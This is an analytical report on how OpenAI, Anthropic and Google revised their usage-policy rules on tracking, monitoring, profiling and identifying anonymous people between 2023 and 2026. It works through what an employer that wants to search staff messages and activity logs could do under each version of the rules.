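# How AI developers have revised their usage-policy rules on surveillance and monitoring since 2023

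## What a usage policy is and when each developer revised its own

A usage policy is the set of rules an AI developer publishes about what people may not do with its models. Customers accept it as part of their contract, and those who break it can lose access to the service. The rules cover everything from weapons and child sexual abuse material to spam and academic cheating. They also limit tracking, profiling and monitoring people, which directly affects employers that want to use a model on their own staff.

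The three developers' policies serve the same purpose under different names. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes "Usage Policies". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced that it was dropping the word "acceptable". Google has a *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

Written rules of this kind became more important once developers stopped vetting each customer's product in advance. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 the company stopped making customers wait for approval of their applications. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register and relied instead on automated and manual checks for violations. A business building on OpenAI's models then had to judge for itself whether its product followed the rules.

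### Whom the rules bind, and how

An operator is an organization that builds on or deploys a developer's model. An employer that uses a model to scan its staff's messages is an operator, and so is a company that sells the employer software to do this.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes individuals using its apps, businesses using its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model), customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or authorized reseller, and the end users of any product that includes Claude. For example, if a vendor builds a human-resources tool on Claude, which it rents through a cloud provider, and sells the tool to a retailer, the policy applies to the vendor, the retailer and the store manager who types in a question. The shop assistant the question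 is about is not subject to the policy unless the assistant also uses the tool.

In practice the vendor carries much of the risk, because it has an account that Anthropic can close, while the retailer may never have dealt with Anthropic. The law firm Marks & Clerk made a similar point in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), writing that a company running a chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to the conduct of its own users and should check whether its terms of use deal with that conduct.

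The contract adopts the rules by reference, which makes the text of a separate document part of the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the Acceptable Use Policy this way, and a person agrees to the contract by using the service. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* included the Prohibited Use Policy "as may be updated from time to time". Under that wording, a business accepts later versions in advance, so Google can change what the business may do without a new signature.

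Some customers also have individual agreements. OpenAI noted in *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a summary of its latest revision, that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. The published policy is therefore the default, and a large customer may have a permission that outsiders cannot read.

A usage policy governs what people do. Developers write other documents to govern how the model behaves, such as Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, and OpenAI's Model Spec. The two kinds of rule can give different results for the same request. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that may block an output, and it tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. It seems just as important for employers to know that a model may comply with a request the policy forbids, and that the operator still isn't permitted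 to make that request.

### The versions since 2023

OpenAI's changelog gives a date and a sentence or two of explanation for each revision. Anthropic explains its revisions in posts such as *Usage policy update* (2025). Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reported the general reasons for Anthropic's latest revision. Google published its first *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* on 14 March 2023 and explained the version that replaced it in a short post, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. For Anthropic's and Google's first policies, the table gives the purpose stated in the policy itself.

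| Developer | Version | General reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 February 2023 | Combine separate use-case and content policies; give more specific guidance for high-risk industries |
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | Make the rules clearer and more specific to each service |
| OpenAI | 29 January 2025 | Clarify prohibitions under applicable laws |
| OpenAI | 29 October 2025 | Have one set of policies across all products and services |
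| OpenAI | Announced 21 October 2026, effective 20 November 2026 | Clarify rules on model training, children and high-stakes uses; add national security principles and approval requirements |
| Anthropic | Effective 15 September 2023 | Help users stay safe and ensure responsible use |
| Anthropic | Announced 10 May 2024, effective 6 June 2024 | Clarify which applications the company allows |
| Anthropic | Announced 15 August 2025, effective 15 September 2025 | Add clarity and detail after user feedback, product changes, new regulation and enforcement experience |
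| Anthropic, as reported by Infobae | Announced 8 October 2026, effective 12 November 2026 | Respond to more capable models and new patterns of misuse; give clearer examples for autonomous tasks |
| Google | 14 March 2023 | Have people use generative AI in a responsible, legal manner |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Simplify the language and regroup the prohibitions, with no new policies |

Google's December 2024 text appears to still be in force. A copy of the policy stored in August 2026 carries the same date, and news coverage mentions no later revision. PPC Land's *Google updates prohibited use policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines* (2024) called the December 2024 text the first comprehensive revision since March 2023, so Google may have made smaller edits in between.

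Developers have given operators different amounts of notice. Anthropic announced each of its last three versions 27 to 35 days before it took effect, and it promises to email customers when it updates the policy. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice in 2026. The 2024 text from Google took effect the day Google announced it.

Nine of the eleven rows describe revisions, and in seven of those the developer said it was making its rules clearer or simpler. Strictly speaking, a clarification changes the wording of a rule but not its substance. Calling a revision a clarification is convenient for a company because it then has no change in substance to defend, and readers can check the claim only by comparing the new text with the old.

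### Checking a stated reason against the text

Readers can check a revision by comparing what an employer could do under the old clause and under the new one. The developer has tightened the rule if the new clause forbids more, and loosened it if the new clause permits more. Readers can then compare this result with the reason the developer gave.

Anthropic's rules on political content illustrate how a usage policy can change between versions. Its 2023 text listed political campaigning, advocacy and lobbying among the uses forbidden to businesses. The next version, *Usage Policy* (2024), placed the ban among the standards for all users and specified that nobody could use Claude to promote a "candidate, party, issue or position", or to lobby officials over legislation or regulation. In September 2025 the company replaced this blanket ban with restrictions on political uses that are deceptive,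 that disrupt democratic processes, or that target voters and campaigns.

Under Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 usage policies, for example, an employer could not use Claude to draft an honest letter to a legislator opposing a bill on shift scheduling. From September 2025, Anthropic's looser rule allowed this.

Anthropic said it made the change because users had found the old approach too restrictive for policy research, civic education and political writing, and it openly presented the revision as a new approach. That reason fits the decision to loosen the rules, but it fits the extent of the loosening less well. The revision also allowed ordinary corporate lobbying, which Anthropic did not name among the legitimate uses that the old ban had restricted.

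The 2024 revision gives a different result. Anthropic said it provided clearer definitions of activities it had "consistently prohibited", which is about right for the employer. But the revision tightened the rules for an employee who wanted to write the same letter from a personal account. The 2023 list addressed only businesses, and that year's general rules didn't prohibit honest lobbying by an individual, but the 2024 text did. In the same post, Anthropic said it was merging its business rules into standards for everyone, which it described as "streamlining". The second step needs a particular person with a particular task because one revision can clarify the rules for one group of users and tighten them for another.

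Anthropic changed the political rules again in November 2026, when it dropped its general ban on personalized voter and campaign targeting. Teknófilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the ban had also applied to non-profits preparing election information in several languages and officials telling voters how to fix a problem with their ballot. Other sections still prohibit targeting that relies on deception or misuses voters' personal data. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) described the company as tightening its election policy, but it also reported the removal of this ban, which loosened the rules for groups such as those non-profits.

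Google's 2024 revision fails the same check. Google wrote in its announcement that the update introduced no new policies, but added that it now allowed exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. The 2023 text allowed such exceptions only for sexually explicit content. The 2024 text lets Google make exceptions to any of the rules, including where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. This loosens the policy, at least for customers whose case Google accepts.

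A revision is harder to assess when the developer says it writes down existing practice. According to Infobae, Anthropic explained several of its 2026 changes this way. The claim may be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it because enforcement decisions are unpublished. Even if it is true, the written policy becomes stricter for an operator who relied on the old wording when the new clause plainly covers a practice that the old one did not. In such cases, it is reasonable to conclude that the text tightened and that the effect on enforcement is unknown.

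### Where the old texts survive

Anthropic keeps old versions of its usage policy on its website. Each shows its effective date and a notice that a newer version has replaced it. The later ones also link to the version before them, but the September 2023 page has no link to an earlier version.

An effective date does not always identify a single text. A second archived copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) has the same date as the first, 6 June 2024, but includes an extra paragraph allowing the company to adapt its restrictions for certain government customers. Neither copy shows when the paragraph was added or removed, so a citation of "the June 2024 policy" on that subject is ambiguous unless it specifies which copy.

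OpenAI's current policy has a "previous version" link at the top and a changelog that goes back to February 2021. The changelog is useful for dates but gives little detail, and its January 2024 entry mentions only clearer and more service-specific guidance. Open Terms Archive, a project that records successive versions of online services' terms, provides a fuller account. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) found that OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists. One restated the existing restrictions with added examples. The other two set rules for people building on OpenAI's services or listing products in its store, including a ban on soliciting sensitive identifiers from end users.

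Google also keeps dated copies. The archived page of its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) links to all past versions of that document, and the 2024 announcement directed readers to the previous version of the policy. But Google's AI rules appear in more than one document, so someone who follows only the Prohibited Use Policy would miss some of them. The additional terms stopped applying on 22 May 2024, when the company's general terms replaced them, except for business partners whose signed agreements refer to them. Google then revised the general terms, effective 30 July 2026, and Gulf News' *New Google update* reported that they also contain AI rules, such as a ban on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

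Guidance pages cause a similar problem, because a company can use them to change how customers understand a clause without changing its wording. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of how the rules apply to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. It is dated 16 March 2026, midway between two versions of the policy, and Anthropic plans to keep adding examples.

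Announcements can leave out changes made in the policies themselves. Anthropic described its 2025 post as a summary of "some of the changes". A year later, Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* compared the old and new policies and found a clause against planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to use. Anthropic's post about that revision had not mentioned search engines.

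## Rules against tracking and monitoring people without consent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each forbid some tracking or monitoring of people without their consent. These rules affect employers, because reading staff messages and going through computer logs are forms of monitoring. The three developers word their rules differently, and how much of an employer's routine checking a rule covers depends on small changes in wording.

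Consent means that the monitored employee agrees to the monitoring. Notice means only that the employer tells staff about it, without asking for their agreement. A company that describes its monitoring in the staff handbook has given notice. It is harder to say whether employees who keep working there have also consented, since they may lose their jobs if they refuse.

Suppose a company has done no more than give notice of this kind. It wants a model to search six months of staff chat messages for people who have complained about a manager. It also wants the model to go through activity logs, which record when each person signs in, which websites they open and how long their keyboard sits idle.

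### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's 2023 policy had two rules on tracking people. One applied to everyone and forbade using Claude to target or track a person's "location, behavior, or communication" without their consent. The other applied only to businesses and was labeled as covertly tracking, targeting or surveilling individuals.

The general rule covered both of the company's jobs, because chat messages are communication, and browsing and idle time are behavior. The handbook paragraph didn't help, because the rule required consent. The clause itself did not require the tracking to be secret. For that reason, one argument the company could have made seems weak: that openly announced monitoring deceives nobody, and the rule stood under a heading on deceptive or misleading content, near fake reviews and pyramid schemes.

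The business rule was harder to interpret because the word "covertly" appeared in its label but not in its description. The description covered looking for or collecting information about people to "track, target or report on their identity", and it listed covert tracking as only one example, alongside facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing. A business could break this rule earlier than the general one, by collecting information for tracking before it had tracked anyone. The rule also made no exception for people who had consented.

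In June 2024 Anthropic merged the two rules into one clause and moved it to a section on criminal justice, law enforcement, censorship and surveillance. The clause covered tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication", still on the condition that it was done without consent. Anthropic dropped the word "behavior" and all of the business rule except three examples (facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing), which it attached to the new clause.

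The company still could not search the chat messages, because the clause still covered communication. It had more freedom to use the logs, since a list of websites visited or minutes idle records behavior and does not reveal a physical location, an emotional state or, in most cases, a communication. The clause still covered door-badge records because they show where someone is. Employers had less freedom to use Claude to work out from the logs who was unhappy, because the clause now covered emotional state.

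The 2024 policy loosened the rule on logs but still forbade collecting or gaining access to private information "without permission". Its examples included health data and non-public contact details. A person's browsing history could well be private information, particularly if it shows visits to a clinic's website. But the rule did not specify who had to give permission, so an employer that owns the computers could argue that it had given permission itself. The old tracking clause left less room for that argument because it required the consent of the person tracked.

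The merger also changed the rule on facial recognition. The 2023 policy listed it among the things businesses could not do, without mentioning consent. The 2024 policy listed it as an example of tracking people without their consent. A company whose staff had agreed to clock in with a face scan therefore had a better case under the 2024 policy. A stricter reading would treat all facial recognition as tracking without consent, but then the words about consent would make no difference to that example.

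Anthropic's announcement of the 2024 revision did not mention that the policy no longer included the word "behavior". Under the heading "Clearer privacy protections", the company wrote that its policy had always forbidden collecting information about people to track them, target them or report who they are. This sentence is close to the wording that the 2023 business rule used and the new policy left out. The announcement then described additions, such as a ban on using biometric data to infer someone's race or religious beliefs.

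Anthropic wanted common rules for businesses and consumers, which explains why the separate business list disappeared but not why the common rules left out some of the conduct on it. Anthropic may have found "behavior" too broad, since almost any analytics product records what its users do, and a ban on tracking behavior without consent would have covered a lot of ordinary software. If so, the change was sensible, but it loosened the rule in a revision that Anthropic presented as a clarification.

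The next revision took effect in September 2025. Anthropic said it had rewritten its language on law enforcement, whose exceptions for back-office and analytical tools had confused people, without changing what it allowed or prohibited. It said it still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. By that account, the rules for employers did not change. The neighboring rule on private information also stayed much the same. ConductAtlas, a service that records companies' terms, quotes a version that still covers health data, biometric data and non-public contact details.

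A more important change for employers came in separate guidance that Anthropic published alongside the 2025 policy, on how its rules applied to agents. An archived copy from December 2025 forbids using agents to monitor or track people's "online activities, behaviors, or movements without notification or consent". This rule brought back the word that Anthropic had removed from the policy in 2024, and it covers the company's activity logs almost exactly.

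The end of the phrase is less strict than the policy, whose tracking clause had required consent since 2023. Read naturally, the phrase allows an employer to use an agent to monitor staff if it has either notified them or obtained their consent, so the handbook paragraph would be enough. The phrase could be read as requiring both, but that would be an odd way to write it. Because Anthropic wrote that the guidance was not meant to replace or supersede the policy, an employer that relied on notice alone would have been following the weaker document.

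On facial recognition, however, the agent guidance was stricter than the 2024 policy. It barred users from using facial recognition or biometric identification software, with no exception for people who had consented. The employer with the consensual face-scan clock therefore had a reasonable case under the 2024 policy but a weak one under the guidance, at least if an agent operated the clock.

### The clause from November 2026

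Anthropic's current clause, which is much longer, forbids targeting or tracking "a person or their property" without that person's consent by monitoring physical location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. It applies whether the monitoring happens in real time, on an ongoing basis or "through analysis of previously collected data".

| What somebody monitors or does | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
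|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Named | Named | Named |
| Location | Named | Named, as physical location | Named, as physical location |
| Behavior | Named | Not named | Partly covered, through online activities and movements |
| Emotional state | Not named | Named | Not named here; a separate rule covers emotion recognition |
| Biometrics | Facial recognition, in the business rule | Facial recognition, as an example | Named, with facial recognition as an example |
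| Associations | Not named | Not named | Named |
| A person's property | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Data collected earlier | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Named |
| Building or improving tracking tools | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Named, in a separate rule |

The words about previously collected data matter most for the company's first job. Under the earlier texts, the company could have argued that searching an archive is not tracking, because it already holds the messages and the model reads them once. Many people would use "track" only for something that continues over time. The new clause removes this argument, because searching six months of stored messages for employees who complained about a manager is an analysis of previously collected data, and it picks out particular people by what they wrote.

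Some searches of the same archive still seem to fall outside the clause. It forbids targeting or tracking a person by monitoring their communications, so monitoring alone does not violate it. If the company asks which customers reported a faulty part, the model reads staff messages without targeting or tracking any employee. The clause is less clear about an investigator who searches for every message about a disputed contract, because the search starts with a subject but may produce a file on the two people who negotiated the contract.

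The newest clause removes most of the latitude the company gained on activity logs in 2024. Websites visited are online activities, and sign-in times for a cloud service very likely are too. Idle keyboard time is less certain, because an employee typing a report in an offline program is not obviously doing anything online. The word "behavior" in the 2023 clause would have covered that case, so the newest clause is longer but not broader on every point.

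The word "associations" is new and could matter a lot at work. Message records show who talks to whom, even if nobody reads the messages. An employer could use them to see which staff had been in contact with a union organizer or stayed close to a colleague who left for a competitor. Under the 2024 clause, the employer might have argued that a list of senders and recipients was not itself communication. The 2026 clause prohibits using such a list to track people's associations without their consent.

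The term "property" is harder to apply. It refers to the person's own property, so the clause covers an employer that tracks an employee's private car through a camera at the gate. A delivery van belongs to the employer, but its position is also the driver's while the driver is in it, and the clause separately covers a person's location and movements. An employer that uses Claude to find the van nearest to a customer has a better case that it is following the rule than one that uses the same data to see which drivers take long lunches.

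Anthropic also changed "their consent" to "that person's consent". The meaning is probably the same, but the new wording makes it harder to claim that somebody else, such as a works manager or the owner of the network, can consent on the employee's behalf. A separate rule on computer security allows tools that intercept communications or monitor devices with the system owner's authorization, so an employer can satisfy that rule on its own laptops and still break the tracking clause.

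The clause probably does not ban all analysis of employees, because the same policy lists evaluating a worker's "performance or behavior" among the high-risk uses it permits, provided that a qualified person reviews the result and the worker is told that AI was involved. Anthropic must therefore expect employers to give Claude some information about individual workers. That can easily include sales figures and a manager's written notes, but not a log of every website a worker opened, unless the worker agreed, because the log comes from monitoring online activities. Employers have to consider where the information came from as well as the decision they want to make.

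### The ban on building surveillance tools

Until 2026, Anthropic's tracking clause covered people who used Claude to track someone. Anthropic now also forbids using Claude to add or strengthen surveillance capabilities in tools or systems "designed for the surveillance uses prohibited in this section".

The new rule affects software companies more than employers. For example, a vendor could use Claude to write a product that secretly records employees' screens but contains no AI and never sends anything to Anthropic. Under the 2024 tracking clause, the vendor could have argued that only its customers tracked anyone, and that they did so without Claude. The new rule applies to the programming itself. It would also apply to an employer's IT department that asked Claude for a script to pull individual employees' private conversations from the chat system without their consent.

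The rule has two limits. First, it covers only work on surveillance capabilities, so it does not cover a programmer who uses Claude to fix the invoicing page of a screen-recording product. Second, it applies only to tools designed for prohibited uses. A product that monitors each employee only if that employee agrees is designed for a use the policy permits. Anthropic also writes that its prohibitions do not rule out any industry or line of business as such, so a company that sells workplace-monitoring software can still be a legitimate customer.

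Many products fall between these cases. A log-search tool works the same way whether or not the people in the logs have consented, and the seller often doesn't know if they have. The policy gives no test for what a tool is "designed for". The test could be what the seller intended, how it advertises the product, or what most customers do with it. A vendor that advertises "invisible" monitoring would fail any of these tests, while a vendor of general security software would probably pass them all, even though some of its customers will use the software to watch their staff.

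The rule is clearly stricter for vendors than Anthropic's 2024 text. That text already forbade building systems to recognize emotions, but it had no equivalent rule against building surveillance tools that track location or read messages.

### The tracking that Anthropic permits

Anthropic's 2026 section on surveillance ends with a list of things it does not prohibit. The first is analysis or tracking that people "have agreed to", such as fraud detection or anti-money-laundering screening on a financial account and consumer apps where a user has opted in. The list also includes journalism, content moderation, authorized security research, analysis of aggregated or anonymized data, and legal research by police and courts.

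Every version of the general clause applied only to tracking without consent, so tracking with consent was never forbidden. The new examples show two rather different kinds of consent. A user who opts in to a fitness app makes a specific choice, while a bank customer usually accepts fraud screening as one of many conditions for having an account. If the second counts as consent, an employer might argue that an employee who signs a contract with a monitoring clause has also consented. None of the examples involves a workplace, so it is unclear from the text whether that comparison works.

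Business Today, an Indian business magazine, summarized the list by reporting that consent-based tracking and fraud monitoring remain permitted. The policy gives fraud monitoring as an example of tracking that people have agreed to, not as a separate exception, as the summary suggests. An employer that wants to check expense claims against employees' locations would therefore still need their agreement.

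For most employers, the most useful item is aggregated or anonymized analysis. An employer could ask Claude how much time a department of two hundred people spends in meetings. It could also remove names from its chat archive and ask for the ten most common complaints about management, but it could not then ask who wrote the third complaint. Anthropic allows the items in this part of the list only if nobody uses them for purposes the section prohibits. In a team of four, a summary may identify people even without their names, so a careful employer would treat it as information about individuals.

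Anthropic's policy exempts journalism only if the reporter does not use Claude for a prohibited purpose, and tracking a person's associations without consent is one. A reporter who uses Claude to map an executive's business connections is analyzing that person's associations without consent, so the exemption would protect very little journalism if Anthropic applied the condition literally. The company presumably means that a person cannot escape the ban by labeling surveillance as journalism, which is a narrower and more reasonable rule than the one it wrote.

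Content moderation raises the same issue in the workplace. An employer could plausibly use Claude to remove slurs or threats from the company chat, even though the model would read everyone's messages. If the employer keeps the results and builds a record of one employee's language, it is using moderation to track that person. The policy does not define moderation or mention internal chat systems, so whether it allows even the first use is a matter of interpretation.

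The list may help security teams less than they expect. It covers authorized security research, which normally means testing systems for weaknesses, but does not mention checking the company's logs every day for signs of a break-in. A security team can fairly say that it is looking for intruders and has no interest in its colleagues. This defense becomes weaker once an alert leads the team to examine one employee's activity for a week. The team is then monitoring a particular person's online activities, and it needs either that person's consent or an interpretation of the policy that the text does not provide.

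### Whether the 2026 revision was a clarification

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of its changes were meant to "clarify existing rules". The misuse that prompted these changes included surveillance, one of seven kinds of harm covered in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

The law firm Marks & Clerk said the revision introduced significant changes for organizations that build on Claude, and listed surveillance systems among the subjects affected. Law firms have an incentive to emphasize such changes and developers to play them down, and the texts partly support both views.

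Anthropic's description fits the rule on messages fairly well. All three versions of the clause mentioned communication, so a reader in 2024 should have expected that the policy barred using Claude to search stored messages for critics of a manager. The words about previously collected data confirm this reading.

The 2024 policy did not name online activities, so on the face of the policy, the 2026 clause tightened the rule on activity logs. Anthropic has some support for saying that the rule already existed, because the agent guidance had named online activities, behaviors and movements since 2025. But the guidance accepted notice in place of consent, and the new clause does not. From November 2026, notice alone was no longer enough for an employer that had relied on the guidance to monitor staff logs with a Claude agent.

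Anthropic still uses the weaker standard elsewhere. In the 2026 policy, the rule on scoring people for trustworthiness applies to scoring done "without notification or their consent". The tracking clause, in the same section, mentions only consent, so Anthropic probably chose the stricter wording for tracking on purpose.

The ban on building tools is the hardest part to call a clarification, at least for vendors whose products did not run on Claude. Anthropic's written policy did not clearly cover those vendors, even if the company had already acted against them. The misuse Anthropic cites is a good reason for such a rule, but as a tightening of the policy rather than a clarification.

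### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI began with less detailed rules than Anthropic. Its February 2023 policy had one line on the subject, which banned "Activity that violates people's privacy" without mentioning tracking, monitoring or consent. The same policy gave Slack, the workplace chat service, as an example of where businesses could integrate OpenAI's models, so the company evidently expected its models to handle messages between colleagues.

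An employer could not learn much from this rule. The company with the handbook paragraph might have concluded that staff have little privacy in a work chat and gone ahead, only for OpenAI to disagree and close its account. A rule this vague seems to give the employer latitude but lets the developer decide what is allowed. Privacy is not among the reasons given in OpenAI's changelog for the February 2023 version.

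By January 2024, OpenAI's rules for people building on its services prohibited spyware, communications surveillance and unauthorized monitoring. Read literally, the word "unauthorized" limited only the last of the three, so a communications surveillance product was prohibited even if someone had authorized it. For other monitoring, the rule did not specify whose authorization counted. An employer that owned the computers could say that it had authorized the monitoring of its own logs.

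OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 replaced those terms with a broader ban on attempts to compromise the privacy of others, including attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" individuals' private or sensitive information "without their authorization".

The word "their" most naturally refers to the individuals whose information is at stake, which closes the gap in the earlier rule that let an employer authorize itself. This makes the rule stricter for the company's second job. But an employer whose staff have all agreed to let it scan their messages is in a better position than before, because OpenAI no longer lists communications surveillance as forbidden in itself.

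The sentence also differs from Anthropic's in what it protects. Anthropic forbids tracking a person by monitoring their communications, whatever those communications contain, while OpenAI forbids monitoring a person's private or sensitive information and does not define "private" or "sensitive." A message telling a colleague about a cancer diagnosis is clearly both. An employee's message asking when the pallets will arrive is probably neither. A complaint about a manager falls somewhere in between, particularly if the employee sent it to one friend in a direct message.

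An employer using OpenAI's models can therefore argue that business records on a business system are not private, which it could not argue under Anthropic's policy. The argument is stronger for sign-in times than for browsing history, and stronger for a channel open to the whole company than for direct messages. It also has a practical weakness, because an employer usually can't tell which messages contain private information until a person or model has read them.

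OpenAI's October 2025 privacy sentence covered searches of stored data a year before Anthropic's clause mentioned previously collected data, because its terms "aggregate" and "profile" both describe things people do with information they already have. OpenAI has no separate rule for people who build surveillance tools. Its ban on malicious cyber activity concerns breaking into or damaging "another's system or property", which does not describe an employer that installs monitoring software on its own laptops, so only the privacy sentence could cover that case.

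OpenAI wanted a universal set of policies, which explains why, since the October 2025 change, the same sentence has applied to a developer who builds a monitoring product and to a manager who pastes an employee's messages into ChatGPT. That aim does not explain why OpenAI changed "unauthorized" to "without their authorization", the part of the revision that gives employers less latitude.

OpenAI kept the sentence word for word in the next revision, effective from 20 November 2026. Consistent with this, the changelog entry does not mention privacy. The sentence limits employers who read staff messages or logs just as it did before, and the company with the handbook paragraph still lacks its employees' authorization. OpenAI also did not add a list of permitted monitoring like Anthropic's, so an employer that wants to analyze anonymized messages has to infer that information no longer linked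 to anyone is probably not an individual's private information.

### Google's clause

Google's rule, the shortest of the three, forbids using its generative AI to track or monitor people without their consent. It does not list kinds of information or ways of monitoring, which makes it strict for the company's two jobs, going through people's messages and going through their logs. Both count as monitoring whether or not the contents are private, and telling people about it is not the same as getting their consent.

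Because it is brief, Google's rule also leaves more to interpretation. It doesn't mention stored data, so an employer could still argue that a single search of an old archive isn't monitoring, an argument Anthropic ruled out in 2026. The exceptions Google introduced in December 2024 apply to this rule too. A university studying how teams communicate might qualify for one as an academic user, but an employer that wants to know who has been complaining about a manager probably would not.

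## Rules on building profiles and identifying anonymous people

An employer can find out a lot about someone without monitoring them over time. It can gather the person's public posts, court records and old addresses into one file. This is a form of profiling, which means combining or analyzing data about a person to describe, classify or predict something about them. An employer can also work out who wrote an anonymous message, for example by comparing its phrasing with messages whose authors it knows.

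Suppose an employee posts an anonymous review on a public job site saying the company keeps a fire exit locked. The company wants a model to compare the review with its employees' public posts and suggest who wrote it. Everything the model would read is public, so a rule that covers only private information does little to protect the author.

### The rule that Anthropic dropped in 2024

Anthropic's 2023 policy barred businesses from searching for or gathering information on a person or group in order "to track, target or report on their identity". This fits the fire-exit review, because the company would be gathering information about its staff to tell a manager who wrote it. The rule made no exception for public information and applied whatever the manager's motive.

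In May 2024, Anthropic announced a new policy and wrote that the old one had "always prohibited" this kind of gathering. But the rule is in neither copy of the new policy that Anthropic has archived.

The word "always" was accurate only for businesses, because the 2023 rule did not apply to a private individual who used Claude to find out who ran an anonymous account. Taken literally, the blog post also describes only the old policy, but most readers would have concluded that the ban continued, because Anthropic mentioned it while explaining how the new policy protected privacy. The customer's contract adopts the policy, not the blog post, so a company that read only the policy would not have learned of the ban.

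Several other clauses in Anthropic's June 2024 policy could have covered some of the same conduct. The tracking clause kept the words "target or track" but applied them to a person's location, emotional state or communication, not their identity. The company with the bad review could argue that it wanted only a name, and that the reviewer had already published the communication. Anthropic could reply that searching employees' posts for a match targets their communication. Both arguments are plausible, so the clause was a poor substitute for a rule that explicitly covered identity.

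The rule on private information was even less useful here. In 2023 Anthropic forbade everyone to "inappropriately use confidential or personal information". The 2024 rule dropped the reference to personal information and mentioned only private or confidential information, which public posts are not. It therefore did little to stop a company from assembling a file on a job applicant entirely from public web pages.

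The 2024 policy also forbade violating people's rights under privacy law, which protected the reviewer as much as local law did. Its ban on harassing or intimidating people would have applied only if the company meant to frighten the reviewer.

Groups also lost some protection. The 2023 rule barred businesses from using Claude to gather information on a group in order to target it, for example by finding out from public posts which employees belonged to a union organizing committee. The 2024 policy forbade inferring union membership from biometric data but did not mention inferring it from people's writing.

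Anthropic loosened its written policy when it merged its lists for businesses and consumers. From June 2024, no clause plainly prohibited a business from identifying an anonymous person through public information. Anthropic may have thought that the phrase "target or track" preserved the old rule.

The gap seems to have lasted until November 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted the tracking clause from the September 2025 policy, which still did not mention identity. When Anthropic announced that policy, it wrote that it continued to restrict profiling, but its 2023 and 2024 policies had not used the word. It may have meant its bans on scoring people's trustworthiness and on sorting them by biometric data, which are forms of profiling but do not cover a file of somebody's public posts.

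Anthropic's guidance on agents filled part of the gap. The March 2026 version forbids using agents to compile or analyze personal information to create profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". The rule has no exception for consent or for companies with a good reason. "Personal circumstances" could cover almost anything about someone's life, such as a divorce, a debt or a long commute.

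The guidance would not clearly prohibit an agent from comparing writing styles. But if the reviewer mentioned caring for a sick parent and the agent looked for employees doing the same, it would be building profiles from personal circumstances, and the company would be breaking the rule.

### The 2026 rule on unmasking and dossiers

Anthropic's current policy forbids identifying, unmasking or locating people from what they do anonymously or under a made-up name. It also forbids compiling dossiers or aggregating personal information on individuals. Both bans apply only if the user does this "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The policy gives the example of doxxing, which usually means publishing someone's identity or private details to expose them to harassment.

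This is a purpose condition, meaning that whether the policy allows an act depends on why someone does it. A hospital that receives anonymous threats against a nurse could ask Claude to compare them with old complaint letters in order to protect the nurse. A manager who wants to harass the fire-exit reviewer could not ask for the same comparison. A rule that required consent would also stop the hospital, since people who send threats will not agree to be identified.

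The purpose condition also allows ordinary record-keeping. Personnel files and lists of emergency contacts both aggregate personal information, so without the condition, the ban on aggregating would cover most of what a human-resources department does.

A reader could take the "in order to" condition to apply only to the part about dossiers, in which case Anthropic would be forbidding all identification of anonymous people, including by the hospital. The comma before "in order to" suggests that the condition applies to both halves of the rule. The example of doxxing also suggests this, since doxxing often begins with identifying an anonymous person.

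Rules that depend on a user's purpose are hard to enforce because Anthropic can see a request but not the motive behind it, and a manager who wants revenge can leave that out. Someone can also reuse the information later for a different purpose. For example, a safety officer might identify an employee who wrote an anonymous review so that the officer can ask which exit was locked. A month later, the employee's manager might use the name to block a promotion. The officer's request followed the rule at the time, and if the manager never used Claude, it is hard to say who broke the policy.

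The 2023 rule also had a purpose condition, but it was much easier to meet. Anyone who identifies an anonymous author for a manager is gathering information in order to report on an identity, whatever happens afterwards. The 2026 clause applies only when there is a hostile purpose or a plan to surveil. For businesses, it is therefore stricter than the 2024 text but looser than the 2023 text.

| What a business does with Claude | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
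|---|---|---|---|
| Names the author of an anonymous review by comparing public posts | Forbidden | No clause plainly forbids it | Forbidden if the purpose is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm; the tracking clause may also apply |
| Compiles a file on a person from public sources | Forbidden if the purpose is to track, target or report on identity | No clause plainly forbids it | Forbidden if the purpose is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm |
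| Sells profiles of people to another company | Not named | Not named | Forbidden without the people's awareness and agreement, if the sale serves a prohibited use |

This makes it hard to tell whether the change fits Anthropic's statement that most of the 2026 changes clarify existing rules. The new clause is stricter than the rule in the 2024 policy, but looser than the ban that Anthropic said in May 2024 had always existed, because a business may now identify somebody for a harmless reason.

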